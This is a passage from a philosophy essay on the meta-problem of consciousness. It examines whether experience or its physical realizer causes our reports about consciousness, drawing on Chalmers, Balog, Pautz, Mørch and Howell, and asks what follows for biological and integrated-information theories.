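However, M is now part of what we wanted to explain, whereas the challenge asked how M helps to cause it. Coming from the central bank is part of what makes a banknote genuine, so nobody could explain how there came to be a *genuine* note without mentioning the bank. But the note's origin does not explain why a vending machine accepts it, because the machine checks only size and ink and would also accept a perfect forgery. Similarly, M might make Ana's belief a real belief about pain without helping to explain why she says "my foot hurts".

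Chalmers sees a limit of this kind. He appeals to phenomenal beliefs to defend their justification, but he grants that the point does not really apply to arguments about problem intuitions, which a being without consciousness might share.

A realizationist could respond that beliefs cause speech. If Ana speaks because of what she believes, and the pain is part of the belief, then the pain helps cause her speech. Yablo discusses a puzzle that shows why this response is insufficient. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that a different liquid fills its rivers and glasses. A thirsty woman on Earth wants water, and her twin on the other planet wants the other liquid, but both reach for the glass in front of them. The fact that the Earth woman's desire is for *water* seems to make no difference to her movement.

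Yablo says this depends on what the desire includes. A "thick" desire includes an inner state that would by itself have produced the movement, and that state screens off the whole desire. A "thin" desire has too little inner detail to leave such a state behind when we ignore its connection to water, so it can still be the cause. If Ana's belief consists of a quasi-phenomenal judgment with a pain added, the belief is thick. The judgment alone would have been enough to make her say the words, so it screens off the belief that contains the pain. To give M a role in her speech, the realizationist has to deny that taking away the pain would leave a judgment that could still make her say them.

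### Balog on topic-neutral explanation

In *Disillusioned*, a reply to Chalmers, Balog argues that our sense that consciousness is puzzling has no complete explanation in topic-neutral terms, even if we can express the puzzlement in those terms. Her first example is someone who likes all carnations except bright red ones. Offered a red carnation, he thinks "I don't want this carnation in my house". The thought does not mention colour, but an explanation of it must, because he would have been glad of an otherwise identical pink carnation. Similarly, Balog thinks a full explanation of the judgment "we have special properties that are hard to explain" has to mention consciousness, although the judgment itself does not.

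Balog needs a case that resembles consciousness in every topic-neutral respect but does not puzzle anyone. Ordinary thoughts may not qualify, because although we can introspect them without finding them especially mysterious, some philosophers think that they feel like something too. So Balog imagines "yogis" who have special concepts for certain states of their own brains. Like our concepts of experience, these concepts apply directly to a state while the person is in it and reveal nothing about how the brain produces it. But the states do not feel like anything, and she thinks yogis would not find them philosophically puzzling. Balog says we cannot explain why we are puzzled and they are not without mentioning consciousness, or "acquaintance", the direct relation in which an experience seems to reveal its own nature.

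The example does not quite establish this. The yogis do not talk about their special states the way we talk about pain, so something in their brains must differ from ours in its effects. We can describe that functional difference without mentioning consciousness. Balog says only that the two kinds of concept match "almost exactly" in function. The silicon duplicate is a more useful comparison because it matches Ana completely and does express puzzlement. If it has no experience, its words must have an explanation that does not mention experience, and that explanation also covers the same words from Ana.

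Balog concedes that if we describe problem intuitions in physical or functional terms, we can in principle explain them fully in those terms. But she thinks this would explain events in the brain, not why people *believe* that consciousness is puzzling, because what counts as an explanation depends on the concepts we use to describe the thing we are explaining. For the same reason, she does not think that theories such as integrated information theory should have to explain our problem intuitions.

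If she is right, experience regains a central role in explaining our beliefs about it, but it is less clear that M does. Balog, a physicalist, thinks that experiences are physical processes and that our concepts of them partly consist of those processes. A biological theorist who identifies pain with electrochemical signalling could therefore say that any explanation that mentions the pain also mentions M, under another name. But a global workspace theorist who identifies pain with a broadcast in the workspace could say the same about the broadcast. The challenge was meant to help us choose between such theories, and Balog's argument would help all of them equally, because it does not depend on which physical process the experience is.

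### What each theorist would have to add

The biological theorist's best option is probably to combine these replies. On this view, pain is identical to an electrochemical process, beliefs about pain contain that process, and removing it would leave no judgment that could explain our speech. The theorist then has to show that these beliefs contain the process *as electrochemical*, not just the pattern it carries. A functionalist can agree that a belief about pain contains the pain but say that the pain is the pattern, in which case the duplicate has it too.

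Experiments on reports could not settle this disagreement. If a researcher changed the chemistry of Ana's neurons but not their pattern of firing, Ana would say the same words whether or not her belief had changed. The theorist would need an independent argument about what such beliefs are made of, or a reason to think that only living tissue could carry the pattern. In the second case, the theorist would have to give up the concession that M is not necessary for the reports.

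A defender of integrated information theory has to do more, starting with showing that high Φ causes reports at all. The theory identifies an experience with the causal structure of the main complex, so a belief that contains the experience would contain that structure. This would help the defender only if the belief lies at least partly inside the complex. If the judgments behind our reports form in the prefrontal areas that proponents place outside the complex, those judgments do not contain the experiences they are about. The defender would have to show that the judgments form inside the complex, or explain what else connects them to it.

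Moving the judgments inside the complex would raise a further problem. In the clear-sky case, disabling Ana's silent neurons would change both her experience and her belief about it, since the belief contains the experience. She could never notice the difference.

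## Whether true reports would be a matter of luck

If Ana's silicon duplicate feels nothing, it is wrong when it says that its foot hurts. Ana is right, but she would have said the same thing if chips had been doing the work of her neurons. A biological theorist who accepts this has to explain why Ana isn't just lucky to be right. Chalmers thinks the best arguments for illusionism rely on this kind of worry. He sets out two such arguments in the 2018 paper and returns to the subject in *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020).

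### Two arguments for illusionism

A debunking argument starts from an account of how people form certain beliefs and concludes that the beliefs are unjustified or unreliable. For example, Richard Joyce argued in 2006 that evolutionary pressures explain our moral beliefs and that those beliefs are therefore not justified. Chalmers constructs a similar argument about consciousness.

1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
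2. Beliefs about consciousness that can be explained in this way are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

The second premise rests on the idea that beliefs with such an explanation would themselves be independent of consciousness, so they could be true only by luck.

The conclusion is weaker than illusionism, because an unjustified belief can be true. Maung (2023), in *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism*, says that inferring a judgment's falsity directly from its origin is a genetic fallacy. He points out that a newborn is conscious but presumably has no beliefs about consciousness, so explaining such beliefs is a different task from finding out whether consciousness exists. Chalmers agrees that the two conclusions differ but thinks people who accept the weaker one will naturally move on to illusionism.

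His second argument is aimed at truth. It concerns phenomenal intuitions, our dispositions to judge and say things about consciousness.

1. Our phenomenal intuitions have an explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If intuitions with an explanation of this kind are correct, they are correct only by coincidence.
3. If our phenomenal intuitions are correct, that is no coincidence.
4. So our phenomenal intuitions are not correct.

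A realist could reject the third premise and say that we are right about consciousness by accident. But that would be a remarkable accident, since billions of people describe their pains and tastes every day.

Chalmers has two replies to the debunking argument that do not carry over to the coincidence argument. One is that the pain is part of a belief about pain, so no full explanation of the belief is independent of the pain. The other is that our beliefs about experience get their justification from direct acquaintance with it, not from their causes. Shabasson (2024) explains in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* that philosophers who hold this view take acquaintance to be non-causal. On their view, someone in pain knows what the pain is like just because she has it. Maung also relies on acquaintance to show how beliefs about experience could be justified even if experience did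 not cause them.

The coincidence argument is about intuitions, which Ana's duplicate shares, not justification. Acquaintance might give Ana an excellent reason to believe that she is in pain, but it would not explain why her words match what she feels.

### Four kinds of independence

Chalmers's other reply applies to both arguments, because both depend on the word "independent". He distinguishes four things it could mean. An explanation of our beliefs or intuitions is

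- *descriptively* independent of consciousness if it does not mention consciousness;
- *modally* independent if everything in it could have occurred without consciousness;
- *causally* independent if consciousness has no causal role in the processes it describes;
- *constitutively* independent if consciousness does not constitute any element of it, and no element of it constitutes consciousness.

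A topic-neutral explanation is descriptively independent by definition. Anyone who thinks Ana could have a duplicate without experience must also accept modal independence. The question is whether these two kinds of independence are enough to make our beliefs unjustified or true only by coincidence.

Chalmers uses beliefs about tables to argue that true reports of consciousness would not be a matter of luck. Suppose Ana believes there is a table in front of her. A neuroscientist could explain her belief by describing her brain activity, without mentioning a table. The same activity could have occurred without a table, for instance if she had been hallucinating. The explanation is therefore descriptively and modally independent of tables. But nobody thinks this makes Ana's belief unjustified, or true by coincidence, because a table did cause her brain activity.

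A physicist could explain the same belief by tracing light from a collection of particles to Ana's eye. The physicist would not mention a table either, but the particles constitute one, so the explanation gives Ana no reason to doubt her belief.

Chalmers suggests that the second premise of each argument is plausible only if the explanation is both causally and constitutively independent of consciousness. A solution to the meta-problem does not guarantee either kind of independence.

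### Causing the reports and merely accompanying them

The realizationist denies causal independence. If Ana's pain is the process that carries out some of the steps leading to her report, it causes that report much as the table causes her belief that there is a table. This reply requires realizationism about consciousness, not just about mechanisms, because the pain itself has to help produce the report.

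Correlationists cannot give this reply, because they think consciousness only accompanies the processes that produce our reports. But Chalmers allows that they can address the coincidence by appealing to psychophysical laws, which are laws of nature that link physical states to experiences. If such a law guarantees that anyone in a certain brain state feels pain, and that state also makes people say they are in pain, their reports will reliably be true.

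A deaf caretaker could know in a similar way that a siren is sounding. One circuit drives both the siren and a warning light that he can see, so he is reliably right even though the siren has no effect on him. But an electrician wired the light and the siren together for this purpose. Correlationists have no comparable explanation of why the laws link pain, rather than pleasure or no experience, to the brain state that makes people complain. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that if experience has no effects, a philosopher who writes correctly about it does so only by "a separate and additional miracle".

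Realizationists hold that the pain Ana reports is also what makes her report it, so they don't need two lines of effects that happen to agree. This is a clear improvement on correlationism.

### The luck that remains

Chalmers admits that even realizationism leaves some sense of coincidence, and he says it is easy to feel that consciousness is "something of a fortunate and optional extra". Something without experience could have carried out the processes behind our reports, and then we would have said the same things and been wrong. The structure of the processes seems to explain what Ana says, but whether she is right depends on what carries them out.

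The comparison with tables is also less reassuring than it seems. Ana can check for a table by trying to touch it, and if it weren't there, she usually wouldn't believe that it was. But if something without experience had been carrying out her brain's processes, she would have been just as sure of her pain, and every later check would have confirmed it. Chalmers recognizes this difference when he says that consciousness has a very strong sort of modal independence, because there seems to be a nearly complete structural explanation of our intuitions that could hold without consciousness.

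Someone who happens to look at a stopped clock at the right moment is lucky to have a true belief about the time, because she could easily have been wrong. Ana is not lucky in this way, since nothing in her life could easily have replaced her neurons with chips. A realizationist can reasonably say that this is the kind of luck that threatens knowledge. But the match between our words and our experience may still seem to need an explanation.

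Illusionists use this feeling against realists. On strong illusionism, there is no experience for our reports to match, so there is no match to explain. The structure of the brain's processes accounts for our confidence. Illusionists can therefore present their view as the simpler one. According to *Not Disillusioned*, a reply to commentators on illusionism, Dennett treats illusionism as the default theory of consciousness.

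Chalmers answers that people sometimes feel pain, and that if strong illusionism were true, nobody would. He concedes that illusionists predict he will find this obvious, so the fact that he does is not evidence against them. He says his evidence is the pain itself. Ana's duplicate would give the same answer with the same conviction. *How can you be so sure?* (Kammerer 2022) argues that people who give this answer cannot show that its crucial premise has the support it needs.

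Explaining the reports may not settle the dispute for either side. White argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that each of the main positions on the hard problem can account for problem reports, and that we can't decide which account is right without already assuming one of the positions. This matters for the first premise of the coincidence argument. Everyone can agree that there might be an explanation of the reports that doesn't mention consciousness. But the two sides disagree about whether consciousness has a causal role in the processes that produce the reports, so the illusionist can't assume that it has none.

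### Pautz's duplicates

Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, a commentary on Chalmers's paper, asks what "lucky" means here and why this luck would be a problem. One possibility he considers is that a fact is lucky if it makes our preferred explanation less probable and some alternative more probable. He then argues that modal independence alone does not create a serious problem of luck.

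His counterexample is a simple biological theory on which experiences are identical with certain carbon-based states, and these states carry out the computations behind our reports. In a different history of the universe, creatures very much like us might have evolved with silicon-based states in the same roles. They would say everything we say about consciousness. But on this theory, since they would lack the carbon-based states, they would have no experiences, only what Pautz calls "ersatz-experiences". The processes that explain our reports could therefore have occurred without consciousness, as modal independence requires.

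Pautz sees nothing miraculous in this. According to the theory, the fact that consciousness accompanies our reports is just the fact that carbon-based states, rather than silicon-based ones, carry out the computations. He contrasts this with a monkey typing a line of Shakespeare, which amazes us because a meaningful sentence stands out among all the things the monkey might have typed. Our being made of carbon is amazing in this way only if carbon-based states stand out among all the states that might have filled the same roles.

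A theorist who wants to use the reply therefore has to deny that our carbon-based states stand out. Pautz suggests adopting "deflationary pluralism", for which he cites work by Geoffrey Lee. On this view, the physical difference between our states and the silicon ones is trivial, and ours are no better in value, epistemic significance, or naturalness (roughly, how far a property marks a real division in nature).

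The silicon creatures would also be right about themselves. On Putnam's imaginary planet, where a different liquid fills the rivers, people who say "there is water in this glass" are saying something true about their own liquid. Similarly, a silicon creature that says "I am in pain" is talking about its own silicon state, and Pautz thinks its belief is true and justified. On this theory, the speaker we compared Ana with is right too, but about a different state, so we lose our reason for calling Ana lucky.

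This works less well for a duplicate on Earth, a case Pautz does not discuss. If engineers built a silicon copy of Ana last week, the copy learned its words from her. So when it tells a doctor that it is in pain, it may mean what the doctor means by "pain". On the identity theory, its report would then be false. But the mistake would not matter much, like that of a visitor from Earth who called the liquid on Putnam's planet "water" and drank it happily.

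If the luck is removed this way, consciousness would have no special value, so Ana's pain would be no worse for her than ersatz pain is for the duplicate. It would have no special authority either, since the duplicate's beliefs about its own states would be just as well founded as hers. People usually ask whether a machine is conscious because they think the answer matters, but on this view they are asking about a detail of its chemistry.

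Some philosophers would accept part of this for other reasons. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, defends his earlier conclusion that phenomenal consciousness probably has no significant normative role. He is replying to Leonard Dung, who defends sentientism, roughly the view that value and moral status depend on the capacity for conscious experience.

### The normative harmony problem

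Pautz does think that a serious problem about coincidence arises for some theories. He says that it requires three assumptions.

1. *Distinctness*: experiences are distinct from all physical and functional states of a person.
2. *Essential normative significance*: experiences give us reasons by their very nature. Pain gives us a reason to want it to stop, and an experience of something red and round gives us a reason to believe that something red and round is there.
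3. *Causal closure*: physical causes account for everything that happens in the physical world, and nothing acts on it from outside or above.

Together, these assumptions create what Pautz calls the normative harmony problem. Brain states cause responses, and the experiences that accompany those states give us reasons for responses. In every case, the brain state causes the response that the experience gives us reason for, and it is hard to say why.

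Suppose rotten meat causes a neural pattern that makes us recoil, while oranges cause another pattern that makes us eat more. The meat tastes bad, which gives us a reason to stop, and the oranges taste good, which gives us a reason to continue. But the psychophysical laws could have paired the patterns with the opposite experiences. Oranges would then have tasted like rotten meat, and since experiences would make no difference to what our bodies do, we would still have eaten them eagerly and called them delicious. Pautz asks why the actual laws instead produce harmony between experience and behavior.

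People's reports would also be false in this scenario, so the truth of our reports seems to be part of the same harmony. Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett draw this connection in *Psychophysical Harmony*, where their examples of harmony include experiences occurring together with reports that they make true. They argue that such harmony is strong evidence for God's existence. Someone who rejects that conclusion still needs another explanation of the harmony, or a reason to think none is needed.

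The problem also matters for realizationists who don't identify experience with M. Pautz describes a view he calls emergent physicalism, on which physical states ground experiences that are distinct from them. The grounding is metaphysically necessary, so the physical states could not have occurred without the experiences. On some theories of causation, the experiences count as causes of what we say. But Pautz thinks normative harmony is just as mysterious on this view, because the laws of grounding still happen to pair brain states with experiences that suit the states' effects.

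A theorist who says that M grounds a distinct experience may therefore give experience a causal role and still face a coincidence. This is a reason to prefer identifying the experience with M. Interactionist dualists reject causal closure, so they can avoid the coincidence in another way. They can say that people stop eating rotten meat partly because the experience itself gives them a reason to stop. Pautz cites a 2019 paper by Brad Saad for this idea.

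Identity theorists reject distinctness, and Pautz thinks they are likely to reject essential normative significance too. They can explain the fit between experience and behaviour in other ways. They can say that experiences justify beliefs because experiences are connected to reliable ways of forming beliefs. They can also say that a bad sensation is roughly one we want to avoid, and that wanting to avoid it is roughly being disposed to act accordingly. It is then no surprise that we generally act as if we want to avoid bad sensations.

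One might object that the identity theory only moves the coincidence. The brain state that makes us recoil is identical with a bad taste, but we can imagine discovering that it is identical with a good one, so it seems lucky that the identities turned out as they did. Pautz replies on the identity theorist's behalf that this objection assumes that tastes are good or bad by nature, whatever effects they have. If they are good or bad only because of how we respond to them, there is no independent goodness or badness for our responses to match.

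Pautz does not accept the identity theory. He thinks it is obvious that some experiences are bad by nature. He also thinks that a colour experience relates us to a simple quality, such as redness exactly as it looks, and that one can fully describe a neural pattern without mentioning any such quality. He therefore still faces the harmony problem, and he says he has no good response to it. He does not think illusionism would help much, because an illusion of pain might give us a reason to avoid it that would also fit our behaviour suspiciously well.

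### Whether biological theorists can pay the price

Block can readily use Pautz's reply, since he is a physicalist who can identify pain with an electrochemical process. But his case for the biological approach began with a doubt about whether the little man's system, or the billion people with radios, would feel anything. This doubt has force because feeling something seems so different from feeling nothing. If ersatz pain were just as bad as pain, functionalists would only have given two slightly different things the same name. Block could still insist on the distinction, as someone can insist that nylon isn't silk without thinking that silk matters more, but this disagreement would be less interesting than the one he started.

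Searle could not accept this consequence without giving up the point of the Chinese Room. If following the rules produced an ersatz understanding of Chinese that was just as good as real understanding, it would hardly matter that it was not real.

Seth would find it difficult too. He has warned against trying to build conscious machines, partly because they might suffer. On the deflationary view, a machine that he considers unconscious might have ersatz suffering that was just as bad, so his warning would have to cover that machine as well. He also can't easily call the physical difference trivial. His theory connects the goodness and badness of emotions with the body's efforts to stay alive, so a machine with no need to stay alive would lack the source of that value.

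A biological theorist who denies that the match between reports and consciousness is luck can try to explain it through evolution. Natural selection works on things that reproduce, and on Earth these have all been living things, so it is no accident that living tissue carries out the processes behind human speech. This answers part of Chalmers's worry, because it explains why our reports come from M and not from another realizer.

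The evolutionary answer does not explain why M is the realizer that has experience. The identity theorist can say that this needs no explanation, because M and the experience are the same thing. But if she also thinks that experience has a special value of its own, it again seems lucky that evolution built us from the one material whose states have that value. The evolutionary answer reduces the luck, but only the deflationary view removes it, and Block, Searle and Seth all have reasons to resist that view.

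### Whether integrated information theorists can pay it

Integrated information theory also identifies experience with the causal structure of the main complex, which its defenders consider physical. They can therefore reject distinctness, but they cannot accept the rest of Pautz's reply. According to Tononi and colleagues, only a conscious entity exists in its own right, and a computer that simulated Ana's brain would not genuinely exist as a single thing, so they can hardly call the difference between Ana and the computer trivial.

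They would disagree with the deflationary view on every point. In their theory, a complex marks the most important division in nature. They would say that nothing could be good or bad for the computer, because there would be nobody in it. They also start from features of experience that they take to be certain, whereas on the deflationary view the computer could be equally entitled to its beliefs about its ersatz states.

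They could also appeal to evolution. In 2014, Albantakis and colleagues simulated the evolution of small artificial agents that had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Agents that evolved to do harder versions of the task tended to have more integrated information, apparently because integrated networks can do more with few units. If brains evolved under similar limits, it is not a matter of luck that creatures who can report their experiences also have high Φ.

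This would explain why such creatures are conscious at all, but not why their experiences fit what they say. Systems with different causal structures can behave identically, as the tollbooth counters do. Two creatures might both spit out rotten meat and say that it tastes foul, even though their complexes differ in structure and the creatures therefore have different experiences. The theory doesn't guarantee that the experience is unpleasant for either of them. This problem is close to Pautz's harmony problem, and it arises even though the theory identifies each experience with a causal structure.

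Under integrated information theory, Ana may even be lucky in the way that someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock is lucky. In the clear-sky case, disabling her silent neurons might make her experience much poorer while she went on calling it rich and unified. An injury or a brief shortage of oxygen can leave neurons unable to fire, so this situation in which Ana is wrong is much closer to her actual one than one in which she has a silicon brain.

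## The stronger claim that only consciousness could produce the reports

Ana's report that her foot hurts would not be true by luck if only a feeling of pain could have made her say it. A duplicate that felt nothing could not make the same report, so there would be no false report to compare with hers. Chalmers suggests that a realizationist could remove the remaining coincidence by holding that only consciousness could realize the meta-problem processes, "perhaps given certain constraints". His example is the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch's phenomenal powers view. In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2020), Mørch works out how the view might explain our problem intuitions.

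### The power of pain

Many philosophers think that an event's effects depend on something outside the event. On one account, pain causes avoidance only because avoidance regularly follows pain. On another, laws of nature connect the two. Either way, if the regularities or laws had been different, pain could have felt exactly as it does and made people seek more of it.

Mørch denies this. She holds that pain makes a person try to avoid it because of how it feels, whatever the laws of nature are. Other motives can interfere, as when a patient sits still for the dentist because she expects a worse toothache later. Pain guarantees only a mental effort to avoid it, which may fail to move the body. But anyone who knows how pain feels can understand why it has this effect and not another.

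Mørch supports the view with a conceivability argument. She thinks that if pain has the power to make people do something, we cannot conceive of pain making them pursue it, or leaving them indifferent, when no other motive interferes. She takes this as a sign that pain has the power to repel by its nature.

Mørch's argument depends on the supposition that pain has a power of its own. She allows that if it had none, and avoidance merely happened to follow it, we could conceive of some other response following instead. She therefore needs separate reasons to believe in causal powers. One reason she mentions is that without them, the world's regularity would be an incredible coincidence.

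Mørch answers the charge that the argument is trivial by noting that the connection between pain and avoidance still seems to hold when we pick out pain purely by how it feels. The argument would be trivial if "pain" just meant whatever makes people avoid it, because then nobody could conceive of pain doing anything else. Supposing that a thing has some power doesn't make the argument trivial either, because it doesn't settle which power the thing has. For example, we can suppose that a billiard ball has some power and still conceive of it passing through other balls instead of knocking them away.

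Harold Langsam defended a similar view in his 2011 book *The Wonder of Consciousness*, although on his account pain causes a desire to avoid it rather than an effort to avoid it. Pautz (2014), reviewing the book, is sympathetic but points out that Langsam does not discuss people with pain asymbolia, who seem not to mind their pain. They are a problem for Mørch too. She could say that their pain does not feel bad, and that only pain that feels bad repels. But she would then have to explain what feeling bad is, apart from making a person want the feeling to stop, or her claim would be trivial after all.

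If Mørch is right about pain, part of the fit between experience and behaviour that troubles Pautz is not a coincidence. People to whom oranges tasted like rotten meat would try to spit them out rather than go on eating them eagerly. She also argues that her view, together with evolution, explains why burning hurts and eating is pleasant rather than the other way round, which would otherwise seem lucky. If pain repels by its nature, creatures that enjoyed burns would have sought out fire, and natural selection would have eliminated them.

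### Attention turned inward

Judging that consciousness could not be physical is a much more complicated response than avoiding pain, and Mørch draws on Langsam to explain how experience might produce that judgment.

Langsam thinks that experiences cause beliefs, and that the belief an experience causes depends on what the person attends to. Attention naturally goes outward, so someone who sees a ripe tomato comes to believe that there is a red thing in front of her. With some effort, she can attend to the experience itself, and the experience then causes her to believe that she is having an experience with a particular quality.

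People's beliefs about this quality may be very different from their typical beliefs about physical things. Mørch thinks this difference would explain much of why consciousness puzzles us. She proposes that experience and inward attention together guarantee certain beliefs about experience, which combine with ordinary beliefs about matter to produce the problem intuitions. She assumes that inward attention is a sophisticated ability that perhaps only humans have, which would explain why other animals presumably don't share our puzzlement.

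To support this claim in the same way as the claim about pain, Mørch would have to show that it is inconceivable for someone to attend to her experience of red and not come to believe that it exists and has a quality, absent an interfering belief such as a conviction that illusionism is true. Mørch admits that such a failure is less clearly inconceivable than someone being drawn to pain, though she does not find it clearly conceivable either.

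She gives two possible reasons for the difficulty. It is hard to form a clear idea of attention, or of directing it inward. Philosophers also disagree about whether believing something feels like anything, so it is hard to judge whether the feel of a belief must follow from the feel of an experience. For now, she says, the solution has to "rely heavily on extrapolation from the pain case".

Pautz asks why connections of this kind should hold at all, and offers Langsam an explanation based on reasons. Pain gives a person a reason to want it to stop, and on one theory, people have whatever beliefs and desires make the best rational sense of their experiences and behaviour. So the best interpretation of someone in severe pain will tend to include a desire for it to stop. This might explain the connection, but it would not help a realizationist much, because it concerns what counts as having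 a desire rather than how pain produces behaviour.

Langsam instead appears to treat the connections as basic facts that we can know by reflection. A second review of *The Wonder of Consciousness* lists among his starting commitments the claim that such knowledge is relatively abundant. Anyone who thinks that only experiments can reveal what causes what will not find his account, or Mørch's, convincing.

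Even if an experience guarantees a belief, it may not guarantee a report. Mørch credits François Kammerer with the objection that a solution to the meta-problem should explain our intuitions as physical or functional states, whereas her argument connects experiences only with other mental events. Pain may guarantee that Ana tries to move her foot, but we can easily conceive of her trying and her foot not moving. We can just as easily conceive of her trying to speak and making no sound. Mørch thinks the solution is probably a form of panpsychism on which physical properties are relations between phenomenal ones. Otherwise, she would accept an explanation that is not fully topic-neutral.

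### Ruling out other causes

A cause can guarantee its effect without being the only thing that can produce it. Beheading guarantees death, but people also die of pneumonia. To show that problem intuitions are not correct merely by luck, Mørch needs a second claim, that no non-phenomenal property has the power to cause them.

She sees no plausible way to defend the claim that only consciousness could produce the reports if non-phenomenal powers exist, because illusionists have already described mechanisms that might produce the intuitions without any experience. So she denies that such powers exist. Langsam's view would not be enough to support this denial because, as Pautz explains, he applies his account of causation only to the mind, not to the rest of the physical world.

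Mørch argues for this denial by first claiming that phenomenal powers are the only causal powers we can know or positively conceive of. Conceiving of something positively means forming some idea of what it would be, rather than just finding no contradiction in it. She then says that we have no reason to believe in inconceivable kinds of power when a conceivable kind is available. It follows that everything with causal powers, including electrons, has phenomenal properties.

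This view fits with Russellian panpsychism. Its proponents hold that physics describes how an electron affects other things but not what it is like in itself, and that the electron's inner nature is a very simple form of experience. If only experience could be the inner nature of physical things, no physical structure could exist without phenomenal properties to realize it, including the structure of the processes behind our problem intuitions.

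Mørch thinks Russellian panpsychism does not solve the problem without phenomenal powers, partly because a panpsychist can believe that the laws of nature could have been different. Under other laws, our intuitions might have come from experiences that nobody was attending to, or from the feeling of accepting an argument for illusionism. These causes would still have been phenomenal, but they would not have justified the intuitions. Her other reason is a problem about whether the way an experience feels matters to what it does.

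### Howell's exclusion problem

In *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, Howell (2014) argues that even if experience is the inner nature of matter, how it feels plays no part in what it causes. He describes three possible worlds. In the first, the inner nature of negative charge is phenomenal redness, the quality of an experience of red. In the second, the inner nature of negative charge is phenomenal greenness, which has all the same effects, and redness is the inner nature of a kind of spin. In the third, either redness or greenness can be the inner nature of negative charge, and things with either quality behave identically.

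If all three worlds are possible, the feel of these properties makes no difference to what they do. Charge needs some inner nature, but any will do. Howell compares this with a red brick that breaks a window, where the brick's redness plays no part in the breaking.

Howell then extends the argument from particles to people. If the feel of the basic properties has no effects, the feel of a human experience made of those properties could have effects only if it had new causal powers. Interactionist dualists already believe in such powers, and Russellian panpsychism was attractive because it seemed to give experience a causal role without them.

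The argument resembles the inference that Block rejected with his example of the hydraulic computer. But Block's reply does not cover what happens in Howell's second world, where redness is still present but does something completely different, as if the same fluid in the same pipes now heated the parts instead of pushing them.

Mørch denies that such worlds are possible. If a property has its powers because of how it feels, it cannot keep its feel and have different powers. In her example, replacing a painlike property with a pleasurelike one would turn repulsion into attraction. On her view, the feel of things explains the laws of physics and the structures that follow from them. This would also answer the objection that the structure of Ana's brain explains her reports better than whatever realizes it, because the realizer would explain the structure.

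Howell had considered a reply of this kind. He grants that his argument may fail if the feel of a property guarantees its powers, but he thinks the resulting view is poorly motivated. People usually turn to Russellian views because they can conceive of a physical copy of a person without experience and infer that such a copy is possible. Descartes and others argued in a similar way that experience could exist without anything physical. If someone rejects Descartes's inference and says that experience necessarily brings physical powers with it, a materialist can more easily reject the inference about the copy.

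Mørch can partly answer this, because she claims that once we suppose pain has some power, we cannot conceive of something that feels like pain having different effects. This is plausible for pain but much less so for redness, since nothing in an experience of red suggests that things with that quality should repel one another, let alone how strongly. Mørch would have to say that particles have feelings more like pain and pleasure, or that their feelings explain their behaviour in some way we cannot yet grasp.

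In *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, Alter and Coleman reject both Howell's argument and a more generic version of it. If they are right, panpsychists may be able to hold that experience has effects without appealing to phenomenal powers. But panpsychists would still have to explain why the experiences that cause our intuitions are the ones that justify them.

### Whether anything else could fill the role

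Pautz doubts that only consciousness could realize the meta-problem processes. Suppose, as Russellian monists think, that special properties that make up experiences realize these processes. He says it is conceivable that other properties, which do not make up experiences, had realized them instead. We would then all have been zombies, beings that talk as we do but feel nothing. So it still seems lucky that the special properties realize these processes.

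Pautz and Mørch disagree partly because they use "conceivable" differently. Pautz calls something conceivable if we cannot conclusively rule it out by reflection. Mørch requires a positive idea of it, and suggests that without one we have no reason to think a non-phenomenal realizer is possible. But such a realizer could be possible even if we have no reason to think so, and the luck disappears only if it is impossible. We may also be unable to imagine non-phenomenal natures simply because our own experience is the only thing we know from the inside.

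The claim is also hard to reconcile with Chalmers's own case against materialism. He argues that zombies are possible because they are conceivable, and that physical facts alone therefore do not guarantee experience. If only consciousness could realize the processes behind our reports, anything with those processes would have at least some experience, so zombies would be impossible.

Even if panpsychism is true, the wrong kinds of experience might still cause the reports. Mørch concludes that on her view only the right kinds of experience can cause problem intuitions. But different experiences can have the same effect, as when fear and disgust both make someone back away. Showing that Ana's pain has the power to produce her report would not show that no other experience has it. To rule out an unlucky duplicate, Mørch has to exclude other experiences as well as non-phenomenal causes.

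### The cost to the original reply

The footnote's reply was that M causes our reports without being necessary for them. A theorist who uses this reply to allow for an unconscious silicon duplicate also thinks that consciousness requires M. If she adds that the reports require consciousness, then they also require M, and she has to withdraw the reply.

She could avoid the contradiction by allowing consciousness without M. The silicon duplicate could then be in pain, and its report could be true. But M would no longer determine which systems are conscious, which is what her theory was supposed to explain.

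The repaired view is close to Shoemaker's conclusion that a functional duplicate without feelings is impossible, though for a different reason. On the strong version of Mørch's view, something has to fill the causal role of pain, and only experience can fill it.

Block could hardly accept that only consciousness could produce the reports, because he thinks there may be machines with access consciousness but no phenomenal consciousness. His comparison with hydraulic and electrical computers also depends on the idea that different things can do the same job, as does Searle's Chinese Room.

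Seth comes closer, because he doubts that a silicon brain could behave exactly like ours. But his reasons all depend on the actual laws of nature. Even if those laws prevent anything lifeless from talking as we do, that would still seem lucky, and Mørch's view is supposed to remove that luck too. Seth would also have to show that nothing lifeless could make our *reports*, which is a stronger claim than saying that nothing lifeless could match us in every detail.

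Panpsychism creates a further difficulty for the view that only living systems are conscious. A biological theorist might say that all particles have simple experiences, but that only living tissue combines them into a subject who can feel pain. The experiences of the particles in Ana's silicon duplicate would then cause its words, but no one would feel pain in its foot. Ana would therefore still be as lucky as before, even though every cause would be phenomenal, as Mørch requires.

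A biological theorist who follows Pautz and treats the difference between carbon and silicon as trivial does not need the repair, because that view involves no troubling luck.

Integrated information theorists accept something like Mørch's second claim, since Tononi and colleagues think that only conscious entities genuinely cause anything. But they also allow experience in very small systems. If a computer simulating Ana breaks up into many tiny complexes, it still produces the words, and each complex may have a trace of experience, but none of them feels a pain in its foot.

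Defenders of the theory would also find it harder than Seth would to deny that unconscious duplicates are possible, because their case for duplicates comes from calculations like those of Findlay and colleagues, not from a guess about what engineers might build. To claim that only high Φ could produce our reports, a defender would have to explain why the results for small systems do not extend to systems that talk about their experience.

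Chalmers's qualification about constraints suggests the more modest claim that perhaps only a system with high Φ could produce our reports using as little space and wiring as a brain does, because integrated networks can do more with few units. High Φ would then be necessary in practice, though not in principle. The theory's own examples don't support this claim well enough, since one of the three tollbooth counters has no integration but does the same job as the others without using more units.

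## What reports are worth as evidence if another mechanism could produce them

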